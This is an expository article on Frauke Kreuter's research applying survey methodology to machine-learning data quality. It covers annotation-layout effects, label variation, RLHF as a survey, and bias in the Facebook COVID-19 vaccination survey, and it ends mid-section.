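# Frauke Kreuter's research on data quality and fairness in machine learning

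## Frauke Kreuter and the survey researcher's view of data

Frauke Kreuter, who holds the Chair of Statistics and Data Science at LMU Munich, is a survey methodologist. She studies how researchers can get accurate information by asking people questions, and what goes wrong when they try. Much of her recent work concerns machine learning, in which a computer program, called a model, learns patterns from examples, called training data, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Many of these examples have a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give, such as "hate speech" or "not hate speech". The label usually comes from an annotator, often a paid online worker. Kreuter and her co-authors look at annotators roughly as a pollster looks at respondents. They want to know whether the answers match what the researchers meant to find out, and whether the annotators resemble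 the people whom the model will affect.

Kreuter came to statistics from sociology. According to LMU Munich's *Data Science* (2021), a profile that marked her appointment, she studied sociology in Mannheim, took a doctorate in empirical methods at Konstanz in 2001 and went straight to the statistics department of the University of California, Los Angeles. She then moved to the University of Maryland, where she became director of the Joint Program in Survey Methodology, and for years she held posts in both the United States and Germany. The German post that matters most for her later work was at the Institute for Employment Research (IAB) in Nuremberg, which studies unemployment and the labour market. She headed its statistical methods group until 2021, according to IAB's *Professor Frauke Kreuter*. She returned to LMU in 2020 while remaining affiliated with Maryland. In 2024–25 she was president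 of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body of American pollsters and survey researchers.

She is also a principal investigator at the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), which researchers from LMU and the Technical University of Munich founded in August 2018. According to MDSI's *MCML*, it is one of six national AI centres in Germany, has permanent funding from the federal government and Bavaria, and comprises more than 40 research groups. Kreuter leads one of these groups, and Christoph Kern, a junior professor at LMU who works on machine learning in social science and on the fairness of algorithms, leads another. The two overlap heavily. Kreuter co-wrote about a third of the 39 publications on the page of MCML's *Research Group Christoph Kern*, and both professors belong to LMU's SODA Lab. Very little of the research is Kreuter's alone,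 and her other frequent co-author is Stephanie Eckman, a survey methodologist at Maryland, especially in the work on labels.

### Total survey error

Survey researchers use a framework called total survey error to trace the ways an estimate can differ from the true value. It divides errors into those of measurement, which concern the answers, and those of representation, which concern the people who give them.

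*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a survey question about how many hours of television people watched per day, on average, in the previous week. The researcher has to put a concept into words, perhaps the time people spend on filmed entertainment. A question about "television" may miss that concept, because some people will leave out the series they watched on a phone. Survey researchers call this a problem of validity, and it arises before anyone has answered.

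*Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024), a paper on what survey methodology can offer the makers of training data, follows the psychologist Roger Tourangeau in dividing the respondent's work into four steps. The respondent has to understand the question, search for relevant memories, combine them into an answer, and fit that answer to the choices on offer. Any step can fail. People misread a word, forget what they did one evening, miscalculate an average, or find that "2 to 4 hours" and "4 to 6 hours" both seem to fit. They also save effort by taking the first acceptable option, a habit known as satisficing. An interviewer or a computer then has to record the answer, and a typing error can turn 3 into 30.

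The gap between the recorded answer and what the researcher wanted to capture is measurement error. In its simplest form, Chew and colleagues write it as

Y = μ + ε

where Y is the recorded answer, μ the true value and ε the error on that occasion. Someone whose true figure is 3 hours might report 2 on one occasion and 4 on another. Errors of that sort tend to cancel when a researcher averages many answers. Errors that lean one way do not: if everybody forgets half an hour, the average comes out half an hour short in a survey of any size.

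Representation starts from the target population, the people the survey is meant to describe. Researchers usually can't reach all of them, so they work from a list, the sampling frame, and anyone not on it has no chance of taking part (coverage error). They then draw a random sample from the list, which will differ a little from the whole list by chance (sampling error). Some people in the sample refuse or never answer the phone, and this leads to nonresponse bias when those who answer differ from those who don't in what the survey measures. In a survey of television viewing, for example, people who spend their evenings at home plausibly watch more television and are also easier to reach.

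The size of that bias follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that 40% of a population do not answer a yes-or-no question. Of those who answer, 70% say yes; of the rest, 50% would have said yes. The researchers see only the answers they received, so they report 70%. The true figure is

0.60 × 70% + 0.40 × 50% = 62%

and the estimate is 8 points too high. In general, if m is the missing share, R the share of yes among those who respond and N the share among those who do not, the truth is (1 − m)R + mN. Subtracting this from R leaves

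bias = m × (R − N) = 0.40 × (70% − 50%) = 8 points.

Two things can therefore shrink the bias: fewer missing people, or missing people who resemble the others more. If N were also 70%, losing 40% of the population would do no harm at all. Sample size does not appear in the formula. What a larger sample does change is the margin of error, which reflects only the luck of the draw:

| People invited | People who answer | Estimate | 95% interval |
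|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 70% | 58% to 82% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 70% | 66% to 74% |
| 100,000 | 60,000 | 70% | 69.6% to 70.4% |

Only the smallest of these surveys has an interval wide enough to include the true 62%. The largest is wrong by the same 8 points but looks far more trustworthy.

In the example, 62 of every 100 people would say yes, and 42 of those (68%) take part. Of the 38 who would say no, 18 (47%) take part. The bias arises when people's willingness to answer is related to the answer they would give, as it is here. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter give the case of a researcher who wants to know how many American adults lack health insurance and hands out survey invitations in doctors' waiting rooms. People in waiting rooms are more likely to have insurance, so the survey will overestimate coverage. The researcher cannot detect this from the completed questionnaires alone and needs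 information from outside the survey, which weighting, the usual remedy, also requires.

### From respondents to annotators

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter presented their paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main meetings, to an audience mostly untrained in data collection. They argue that collecting labels is similar enough to running a survey that the same errors occur and some of the same remedies work. An annotator, like a web survey respondent, sees a prompt and a set of answer choices. Some tasks are factual, such as deciding whether a photo contains a bicycle. Others ask for an opinion, such as which of two chatbot replies is more helpful, and developers use these opinions to steer chatbots towards the replies people prefer.

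The three authors acknowledge that labelling differs from answering a survey. A survey respondent answers many different questions until the survey ends, whereas an annotator may answer the same question about hundreds of items and stop at any time. Most survey questions are about the respondent, while most labels are about something else. A pollster wants to know what share of the public finds a post offensive, while a developer wants a model that can judge posts nobody has labelled yet. It is therefore less important that the labels on each post reflect public opinion, as long as the dataset as a whole does. In Chew and colleagues' version of the equation, the true value μ belongs to the respondent in a survey but, at least on the traditional view, to the item in labelling.

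Surveys and labelling both need accurate answers and the right mix of people, according to the 2024 paper. On accuracy, the paper uses the survey literature to make predictions about labelling. An annotator who has seen one vicious post may find the next one mild. Instructions above an eighth-grade reading level will probably lower quality, as they do in questionnaires. These were hypotheses, and Kreuter and her co-authors knew of no research testing the one about reading level on annotators. They did have some experimental support, chiefly from work with Kern in which changing the layout of the labelling screen altered both the labels and the models. At least one worry from survey research did not seem to apply to labelling, since fewer than 3% of annotators used a "don't know" button when they had one.

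The argument about annotators follows the same logic as the waiting-room example. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter imagine a keen cyclist who is fed up with cars in the bike lane. This cyclist is more likely than others to sign up for a job labelling photographs of possible bike-lane violations, and more likely to see a violation in them. A model that learns from many such cyclists will be too strict. Annotators are an unusual group. Of those who helped to train InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi. These figures alone do not prove bias, because under the formula bias arises only if the missing people would also judge differently. However, the researchers cite two studies in which models made different predictions depending on whether, for example, women or men had labelled the data.

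Parts of the framework had to change for its new use. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for AAPOR members (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), uses the representation branch to cover the choice of annotators and also the choice of items, which has no close counterpart in an ordinary poll. The word "representative" changes its meaning too. A survey researcher wants rare groups to appear as often as they do in the population, but a developer often wants far more of them, because a model learns little about something from three examples.

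### What should AI systems align to?

The 2024 paper left a large question in a footnote: should annotators represent the people who use a model or everyone it affects? An example Kreuter gave LMU in 2021 shows the difficulty. A Google image search for "university professor" used to return only men, but within a month in 2019 the results changed to about equal numbers of men and women. Kreuter said the earlier results were not entirely wrong, at least for Germany, which still had more male than female professors. Whether the new results were better depends on whether the search should match the world as it is.

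Alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with human values and social norms. In *Adaptive Alignment*, an invited talk at ICML in July 2025, Kreuter (2025) asked what exactly the systems should align to and how anyone would know whether they had succeeded. She suggested that developers could use decades of survey archives and international studies of values as benchmarks for how a model represents human norms. Drawing on survey research, she also warned that question wording can influence the people who give feedback to an AI system, and that these people may not be representative of the public. Because norms change, she argued, developers need to keep updating the data, which in her view takes lasting cooperation with social scientists.

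Good survey data on a norm can accurately describe what people think, but it does not settle whether a model ought to follow that norm. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2026 course with the example of anti-gay tweets that a straight majority might rate as harmless.

Kreuter had made a similar case to her profession two months before the talk, in her presidential address to AAPOR. In the spoken version, AAPOR's *2025 Presidential Address* (2025), she pointed to ICPSR, a social science data archive with about 7 million variables from over 21,000 studies, and asked listeners to imagine it as training material for AI. She also wanted surveys to become tests for AI, alongside the bar exams and mathematics problems. Folktables, a benchmark built from the American Community Survey and already widely used by AI researchers, is a precedent. *Public Opinion Quarterly* printed a version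 of the address in November 2025. This version, Kreuter's *AAPOR Presidential Address* (2025), opens with the colleagues who could not attend because of contract freezes, suspended grants and budget cuts across the US federal statistical system. Her proposal depends on high-quality surveys, whose funding is in doubt, and in the address she wondered whether AI companies might help pay for them.

### Could scale make careful collection unnecessary?

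A machine-learning engineer could fairly reply that random mistakes average out in a large enough dataset. To deal with the remaining mistakes, engineers have algorithms that find suspicious labels and correct them or give them less weight, and Chew and colleagues accept that such methods make models more robust. Language models can also now do much of the labelling at little cost. The 2026 course also lists evidence that these models match people on narrow, well-structured tasks, beat online workers in some comparisons, and can produce labels about as good as human ones for training.

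As the table above shows, collecting more labels from the same kinds of people leaves the bias unchanged. Correction algorithms also have limits. Many assume that wrong labels occur at random or at a fixed rate for each category, but Chew and colleagues argue that human error has more structure, because some items mislead nearly everyone and some annotators consistently lean in one direction. An algorithm that looks for labels that disagree with the rest will have trouble finding a mistake that most annotators share, and it cannot recover the judgment of people who never took part.

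Kreuter applied the same reasoning to language models in the AAPOR address. She said AI could eliminate nonresponse, since anyone can generate as many artificial respondents as they like, but had so far not solved nonresponse bias. In the worked example, a model trained only on data from the people who answered might well fill in 70% yes for the missing 40%, and the estimate would stay at 70%. In 2024, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter had also written that language models used as annotators show many of the response biases of the people whose text they were trained on, and that models trained on other models' output can degrade, an effect known as model collapse. The second point seems weaker, because it applies most to models trained on machine-written text over several generations, and less to a project that has a language model label new posts by real people.

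The 2026 course offers a stronger reply, which is that without outside data from people, nobody can tell whether artificial answers are right. If humans drop out of the process altogether, the evaluation becomes circular. This argument is strongest for matters of opinion, where the model is supposed to learn human judgment itself. The 2024 paper acknowledges that who did the labelling may have mattered less for recognising handwritten digits or telling cats from dogs. The case for human data is also easier to make for checking models than for training them. Checking takes far fewer labels than training, so cheap machine labels could supply most of the total while developers still depended on a smaller set of carefully collected human answers.

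## How the collection of labels changes what models learn

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the layout of a labelling screen matters. In November and December 2022, 917 online workers in the United States labelled 3,000 English-language tweets from an existing collection for hate speech and offensive language. All the workers read the same definitions and examples, but each was randomly assigned one of five layouts. The simplest put both categories and "neither" on one screen, and workers ticked whatever applied. Two layouts put the questions on successive screens, in one order or the other. In the last two, workers answered one question for their whole batch of up to 50 tweets, then went through the batch again with the other question. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

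Survey researchers had reason to expect a difference, because the order and wording of questions can change people's answers, especially on matters of opinion. In 2022, Jacob Beck, Eckman, Robert Chew and Kreuter had found that annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The new experiment also trained models on the labels.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
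|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| Whole batch for hate speech, then for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
| Whole batch for offensive language, then for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

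The tweets were the same throughout and workers were assigned to layouts at random, so the experiment is good evidence that layout changes labels. The widest gap on hate speech was 6.7 percentage points, or nearly 600 of some 9,000 labels. Kern and colleagues use the term "annotation sensitivity" for the effect of collection methods on labels and on the models trained on them.

The cause is less clear. People who saw everything on one screen may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both categories side by side may have made them think more about the distinction. In the batch layouts, workers applied each label less often when its question came second, perhaps because they were tired. The experiment could not separate these explanations, and its designers later wished they had added a version with the buttons in reverse order.

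They trained a separate copy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on each layout's labels for 2,250 of the tweets. They then tested every copy on labels from all five layouts for the other 750. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of tweets labeled offensive (or hateful) by people that the model flagged and the share of the remaining tweets that it did not flag. Guessing scores 0.5. The best and worst training layouts differ by only 0.030 for offensive language and 0.023 for hate speech. The ranking of the layouts also depends on the measure. On hate speech, the one-screen layout came fourth of five by balanced accuracy but first by another common measure, which scores how well a model ranks hateful tweets above the others.

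Models also did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the other layouts. A model that had learned a notion of hate speech specific to its layout should have done better on labels collected the same way. On the ranking measure, the layout used for the test labels made more difference than the layout used for the training labels. A model's published score may therefore depend on which layout the annotators used to label its test data.

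The five models agreed with one another on hate speech more closely than the majority labels from the five layouts did, so training apparently removed some of the differences. Some of the disagreement among the labels would have arisen anyway, because each layout had different annotators and only three labels per tweet. No layout was clearly best, and Kern and colleagues advise developers to use several.

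### When is disagreement a mistake?

Nobody knows the right number of hateful tweets in the sample, so it is hard to say which layouts produced worse labels. The layout effects are errors if each tweet has one correct label, but if the different sets of labels are equally valid, whoever designed the screen changed what counted as hate speech, probably without noticing.

The 2026 framework of Chew and colleagues is an attempt to measure which of these situations a dataset is in. It splits the error in a label into three parts:

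Y = μ + β + ρ + σ

As before, Y is the recorded label and μ is the true one. β represents difficulty that belongs to the item, as in the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which leaves any reader unsure whether the bird or the cage can talk. ρ represents the annotator's stable tendencies. For example, someone without medical knowledge may wrongly reject a true claim about vitamin D every time it comes up. σ represents situational noise, as when a person correctly says on Monday that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is, but says the opposite on Tuesday because they are tired or distracted.

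Because labels are categories, the terms add up to a score, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts into the probability of a correct label. A score of 2 gives a probability of 88%. If the item is harder by 1, the probability falls to 73%, and if the annotator is also worse by 1, it falls to 50%. The weaker annotator therefore lowers the probability by 23 percentage points on the hard item, but would lower it by only 15 on the easy one.

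A growing number of researchers, among them Barbara Plank, Kreuter's co-author on the 2024 paper, object to the single μ. They argue that people can read the same item differently with equally good reason, which they call human label variation. Chew and colleagues accommodate this by letting the truth differ between annotators:

individual truth = μ + δ

where δ is one annotator's settled difference from the shared reading of an item. One person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, and neither has slipped. Error still exists in this version, but it now means failing to express one's own view. Someone who considers sarcasm offensive and keeps missing it makes errors by that person's own standard.

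To test the idea, they needed labels that the annotators had later reviewed, so they used the VariErr dataset. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and gave their reasons in writing. Two months later, the same four people judged all the labels and reasons without knowing who had written them.

The two definitions of truth gave almost opposite results. When the consensus counted as the truth, errors varied more between sentence pairs (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the scale of the score) than between annotators (0.30) or occasions (0.22). When each annotator's own later verdict counted, errors varied greatly between annotators (1.19) and hardly at all between sentence pairs (0.05). Ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of a label that departed from the consensus, but annotators were less likely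 to later reject their own labels on those pairs than on others. This is consistent with many of the dissenters having a considered reading of their own. The ninefold figure should be discounted somewhat, however, because the researchers identified ambiguous pairs from the pattern of labels itself.

To choose between the definitions, Chew and colleagues test what best explains whether a reviewer accepts a label. If the sentence pair explains most of the variation, the annotators were probably all aiming at one truth and found some items hard. If acceptance depends more on who gave the label and on which labeller is paired with which reviewer, individual truths are more plausible. On VariErr, the variances were 0.94 for sentence pairs, 1.16 for reviewers, 0.23 for labeller-reviewer pairings and 0.02 for labellers. They conclude that the dataset is closer to individual truth.

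The numbers support a weaker conclusion. In the pattern the paper describes for individual truth, labellers and pairings far outweigh items, but here items outweigh the two combined by nearly four to one.

The deciding evidence is the variation among reviewers, but a reviewer who accepts most labels may simply be lenient. Four people are also too few to say much about how people in general vary. Chew and colleagues are cautious about the pairings, since two people may agree because they share a shortcut or learned from the same examples. They call the test "evidence toward, not a proof of" human label variation.

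The dispute over whether disagreement among annotators reflects error is easier to settle for single labels than for whole datasets. If an annotator rejects their own label on second reading, both sides would call it a mistake, but if they stand by it, they may have different values or may have misunderstood the instructions both times. Mistakes that all annotators share are even harder to identify, because μ and β both belong to the item and we cannot separate them using the labels alone.

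If hard items cause most of the disagreement among labelers, developers should spend their money on clearer items and instructions. If people hold settled but different views, it makes more sense to keep every label and train the model on the spread of answers than to take a majority vote. Telling these cases apart requires repeated judgments from the same people, which few datasets contain. The framework also has no term yet for screen layout, which Chew and colleagues leave to future work.

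### Human feedback as a survey

Chatbots learn from people's opinions through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which reply a rater would prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The raters see only a tiny fraction of the replies they influence, so a habit in their choices can affect many replies they never see.

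D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is part survey, because it collects and combines people's judgments, and part content moderation, because the result determines what a chatbot may say. They focus on how developers choose and instruct raters. CNTR's *Are Preferences the Currency of Democracy?* (2025), a post from a research centre at Brown University, describes how companies commonly screen raters for agreeable preferences, then instruct them on what words such as "helpful" and "harmless" should mean. The resulting preferences are therefore partly the company's.

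D'Alonzo and colleagues apply the standards of survey research and find four weaknesses. The first is validity, since a rater asked for the more helpful reply might reward the longer or more confident one. Developers also fail to define adequately whose preferences they want. They filter out disagreement or collapse it into a single signal, then interpret that signal as human preference in general. Viewed as content moderation, the process builds rules so deeply into the model that outsiders have trouble examining them.

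The evidence for this is a close reading of published documents, including OpenAI's technical reports and product documentation since 2017. The paper concludes that companies disclose too little for anyone to judge whether their models reflect a plurality of views. Similarly, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data, citing a document on the o3 and o4-mini models that mentions "human trainers" only in passing.

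A developer could reply that raters are meant to follow instructions, because a company that wants its chatbot to refuse certain requests has good reason to tell them so. This is a fair defence of giving instructions, but it undercuts the claim that the chatbot has learned what people prefer. Newspaper moderators likewise remove comments according to a policy, and their decisions aren't treated as a measure of public opinion.

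Collection procedures can affect how chatbots behave. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes early Anthropic models that recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Anthropic's researchers attributed this to how they had collected the data, which did not teach the models what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like. Increasing the share of prompts about helpfulness partly solved the problem. The researchers did not test their diagnosis with a randomised comparison.

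Newer feedback also contains situational noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated their comparisons of replies three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers then tested models only on cases where a rater had found one reply "much better", because the weaker preferences were too inconsistent. The repeat test was small, and the study did not vary the screen raters saw.

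Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 experiment on a current chatbot, with raters randomly assigned to different layouts and a separate model trained on each group's answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the design of rating interfaces "more of an art than a science" because the effect of subtle changes is not well studied. The survey literature and the BERT results make it likely that layout affects raters' answers. It is unknown how much of that effect would carry over to a model that has already learned from vast amounts of other text.

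### People and AI models as annotators

Many developers now have an AI model suggest labels and pay people to check them. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by having 2,784 participants check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. For each of ten tables, participants saw a figure "according to the AI" and accepted it or flagged it as wrong. The researchers had prepared these suggestions by hand, imitating the kinds of errors that language models make, so they knew which ones were wrong.

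The researchers varied three things at random. Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they flagged an error. The first three suggestions a participant saw were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. Only the last seven tables, four of them with wrong suggestions, counted towards the results.

Neither the bonus nor the early suggestions made a meaningful difference, but having to type a correction led participants to flag fewer suggestions and miss more errors. Kreuter and Eckman knew this behaviour from surveys, where respondents learn that a "yes" brings follow-up questions and start to answer "no". However, participants who had to type also raised fewer false alarms. According to the preprint by Beck and colleagues, their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and a regression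 that accounted for participants' characteristics showed no difference. The extra work therefore matters most where a missed error is worse than a false alarm. The researchers suggest having different people flag and correct errors, so that flagging one doesn't create more work for the person who flags it.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Of the participants, 1,230 had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and the sceptics among them caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something else about sceptics may explain the result. Their advantage in overall accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong, which was four times in seven in the scored tables. Suppose, with invented figures, that sceptics miss 25% of errors and wrongly flag 25% of correct suggestions, while enthusiasts miss 40%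 and wrongly flag 15%. At the experiment's error rate, sceptics would be right 75% of the time and enthusiasts 71%. If the AI erred only 5% of the time, enthusiasts would be right 84% of the time and sceptics 75%, although enthusiasts would still miss more of the AI's errors.

The study also gives some support to the expectation that AI annotators will replace human ones. Participants caught 82% of garbled figures but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Just 21% accepted the correct suggestion on one difficult table. A capable model or an expert might well do better, and there is little reason to keep using untrained workers on principle for factual tasks like this. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show whether the supposed AI helped or hindered.

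Replacing human annotators with models does not remove the terms in Chew and colleagues' equation. Some items are still hard. Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, found that three leading models reasoned for longer on the cases that took people longer to decide. The annotator's stable tendency, ρ, may become a bigger problem. When 900 people each label a few items, their individual tendencies partly cancel across the dataset, but when one model labels everything, its tendency affects every label. Asking the model again removes only the situational noise. Using several different models would help to the extent that their tendencies run in different directions.

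People who check an AI's suggested labels may agree with one another because they have all seen the same suggestion. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators, a common measure of quality, can then make the labels look better than they are. Developers can guard against this by having some people, or a few experts for factual tasks, label a sample of items without seeing the AI's answer.

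## Whom the data represent, and how to correct for those missing

A well-written question is of little use if the people who answer it don't represent the population. In May 2021, a Carnegie Mellon University survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, estimated that 70% of American adults had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose. The actual figure was 53%, as Coy reported in the *New York Times* column *Are Vaccine Polls Flawed?*

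The American survey began in April 2020. Later that month, the University of Maryland programme that Kreuter directed launched a global counterpart. *Partnering with Facebook on a university-based rapid turn-around global survey* (Kreuter, Barkay and colleagues, 2020) sets out the global survey's design. Kreuter did not run the American survey, but she co-wrote, with 12 others, *The US COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey* (Salomon, Reinhart and colleagues, 2021), which covers its first year.

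Every day Facebook drew a random sample of its active adult users and showed them an invitation at the top of their News Feed. Those who accepted went to a questionnaire outside Facebook, so the company never saw their answers, but it learned who had finished and supplied a weight for each of them. Someone with a 1% chance of responding would count for 100 people, and someone with a 2% chance for 50. Facebook then adjusted the weights so that the weighted sample matched the whole adult population, including people without accounts, in age, gender and state.

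In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (*Nature*, December 2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared this survey and two others with official vaccination records.

| Survey | Responses | Overestimate in May 2021 | Weights include education and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon and Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | No |
| Census Bureau's Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points | Yes |
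| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points | Yes |

To explain how so large a survey could miss by so much, Bradley and colleagues use a formula from one of their number, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who answered, and σ is the spread of the outcome in the population. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being vaccinated and being in the data. With 255 million adults and 250,000 respondents, the square root is about 32, and σ is about 0.5. A correlation of only 0.011 then produces an error of 17 points.

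The same figures imply that the survey estimated the national rate about as accurately as a simple random sample of 9 people would have. A simple random sample of m people has an expected squared error of σ²/m, which equals 0.17² when m is about 9. This fits the published estimate that the survey was equivalent to a random sample of fewer than 10 people in April 2021.

Bradley and colleagues call this the Big Data Paradox. In *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post about reactions to the article, they quote the statistician Andrew Gelman's objection that a smaller version of the same survey would have been just as biased. The nonresponse formula shows that Gelman is right, but a smaller survey's wider margin of error would have made readers more cautious.

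Education explains some of the error. People who had not finished high school made up 12% of the population but 4% of the weighted Facebook sample, according to Salomon and colleagues, and less educated people were also less likely to be vaccinated. Facebook's weights did not adjust for education, but the Census Bureau's did, and its survey was still off by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues also recalculated the results of one Axios-Ipsos wave from March, weighting only by age and gender, roughly as Facebook did. The error rose to 2 points, while the Facebook survey's was 11 at the time. Recruitment therefore seems to have mattered more than weighting. Ipsos recruits its panel by post and gives tablets and internet access to members who have none at home.

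### Could the survey still measure change?

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped run the American survey, replied to an early version of the critique in *Big data, big problems*. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination but said its purpose was to detect trends and compare places. The early version had equated the survey to a random sample of 20 people, rather than 10, but a sample of 20 is too small to rank 50 states. By early May, the survey's ranking of the states by vaccination rate correlated at 0.8 with the official ranking. Even in late March, when the states differed little and the survey ranked them badly, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well.

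Reinhart and Tibshirani also questioned whether differences in who answered explained all of the error. Axios-Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine, and "Yes, I have" was one of the options. An unvaccinated person could say yes on behalf of a relative, which may have been less embarrassing than a plain no. If so, part of the gap between the surveys was measurement error. They offered this only as a possibility and had no experiment comparing the two wordings.

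The argument about trends is harder to accept in full. In 2020, Kreuter and colleagues advised analysts to focus on changes over time, because errors were likely to stay constant over short periods and so cancel out. But the survey's error grew from a few points in January 2021 to 17 points in May. Reinhart and Tibshirani used a simple model to show that this could happen without any change in who responds. In their model, half the population answers the survey at a rate of 2%. The other half answers at 0.5% and is half as likely to be vaccinated, so the first half supplies 80% of the respondents.

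| Vaccinated in the first half | Vaccinated in the second half | True rate | Survey estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| 80% | 40% | 60% | 72% |

The error grows from 3 points to 12 even though nobody has become more or less willing to answer. This is a good argument against the claim that the data were deteriorating. It also means that the survey shows a rise of 54 points when the true rise is 45, because the error in this model is a fixed proportion of the rate. An error of a fixed number of points would cancel out when calculating the change. The survey could show that vaccination was rising, and roughly where, but not by how much. Later in 2021, even the direction became less reliable. Coy noted that the survey had recently shown little change while actual vaccination rates rose.

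The global survey had worse problems in India. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues found in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024) that it overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points, despite about 25,000 responses a week. Only 40% of Indian adults were active on Facebook, compared with 87% of Americans. After weighting, 74% of the Indian sample had been to college, compared with 13% of the population. Men still made up 66% of the sample even though the weights were supposed to correct for gender, perhaps because people share accounts or give a different gender on their profiles. The survey's vaccination estimates were about as accurate as those from a random sample of two people. It measured changes over time better than levels, which gives the American team's defence some support.

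Small surveys can also have large errors. An Indian telephone survey with 2,700 responses a week was 14 points too high. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* examined 34 surveys and found that 24 significantly overestimated COVID-19 vaccination among people aged 18 to 59. The median error, in either direction, was 9.8 points.

### Copying the labels of under-represented annotators

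Annotators are seldom a random sample of anyone, so developers face the same difficulty with labels. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, whose authors include Kreuter and Kern, adapted survey weighting to training data. The name stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication. Each group of annotators gets the weight

w = P / S

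where P is the group's share of the target population and S its share of the annotators. The developer multiplies all the weights by a convenient constant, rounds them to whole numbers, and copies each label until it appears that many times.

Suppose each tweet has six labels from type A annotators and three from type B, while the population is half A and half B. The weights are 0.5 ÷ 0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5 ÷ 0.333 = 1.5 for B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2. Each type A label therefore appears once and each type B label twice, so the tweet now has six of each.

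To test the method, the researchers simulated annotators. For each of the 3,000 tweets in the layout experiment, they calculated the share of 12 real annotators who had called it offensive. They made type A annotators less likely than that share to call the tweet offensive and type B annotators more likely, by the same margin, which they varied from 5 to 30 percentage points. They then trained copies of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on four sets of simulated labels: a balanced set (six A and six B), two unbalanced sets (six A and three B, nine A and three B), and the set repaired with PAIR.

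They measured the gap between each model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of real annotators who had called it offensive. If half of them did and the model predicted 30%, the gap was 20 points. For offensive language, the gap grew with the margin when the training labels were unbalanced. With PAIR, it stayed about as small as with the balanced labels. But the models' yes-or-no decisions hardly differed. A model that lowers its estimate from 90% to 75% still flags the tweet, so a developer who checks only the decisions could easily miss the bias. PAIR matters most when someone uses the probabilities themselves, for example to decide which posts a moderator should see first.

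PAIR did not help with hate speech. Only 16.7% of the labels were positive, and the simulation handled rare labels poorly. If no real annotator called a tweet hateful, a margin of 20 points gives type B people a 20% chance of calling it hateful but leaves type A people at 0%, since the chance cannot be negative. A balanced pool then averages 10%, while the benchmark is still 0%. This may be why the balanced labels produced worse scores than the unbalanced ones at some margins. Among tweets that divided the real annotators fairly evenly, PAIR improved the probabilities for both kinds of label, but there were only 267 such tweets for offensive language and 360 for hate speech.

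The simulation was also a favourable test, because A and B differed in exactly the way the weights corrected. A developer has to know which characteristics affect the labels, obtain them truthfully from annotators and find reliable figures for the population. If keen cyclists are too strict about cars in bike lanes, weighting the annotators by age and sex will not help unless age and sex are related to cycling. If a group is absent, there are no labels to copy. Copying labels also adds no information. The dataset in the example contains twelve labels after the correction, but by the usual formula for the effect of unequal weights, the nine original labels give only about as much precision as eight equally weighted ones.

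### One model for many populations

PAIR also needs a target population from the start, but a developer may not know where others will use the data. Michael Kim, Kern, Shafi Goldwasser, Kreuter and Omer Reingold addressed this problem in *Universal Adaptability* (*PNAS*, 2022), which compared the usual remedy, propensity weighting, with a method from research on algorithmic fairness.

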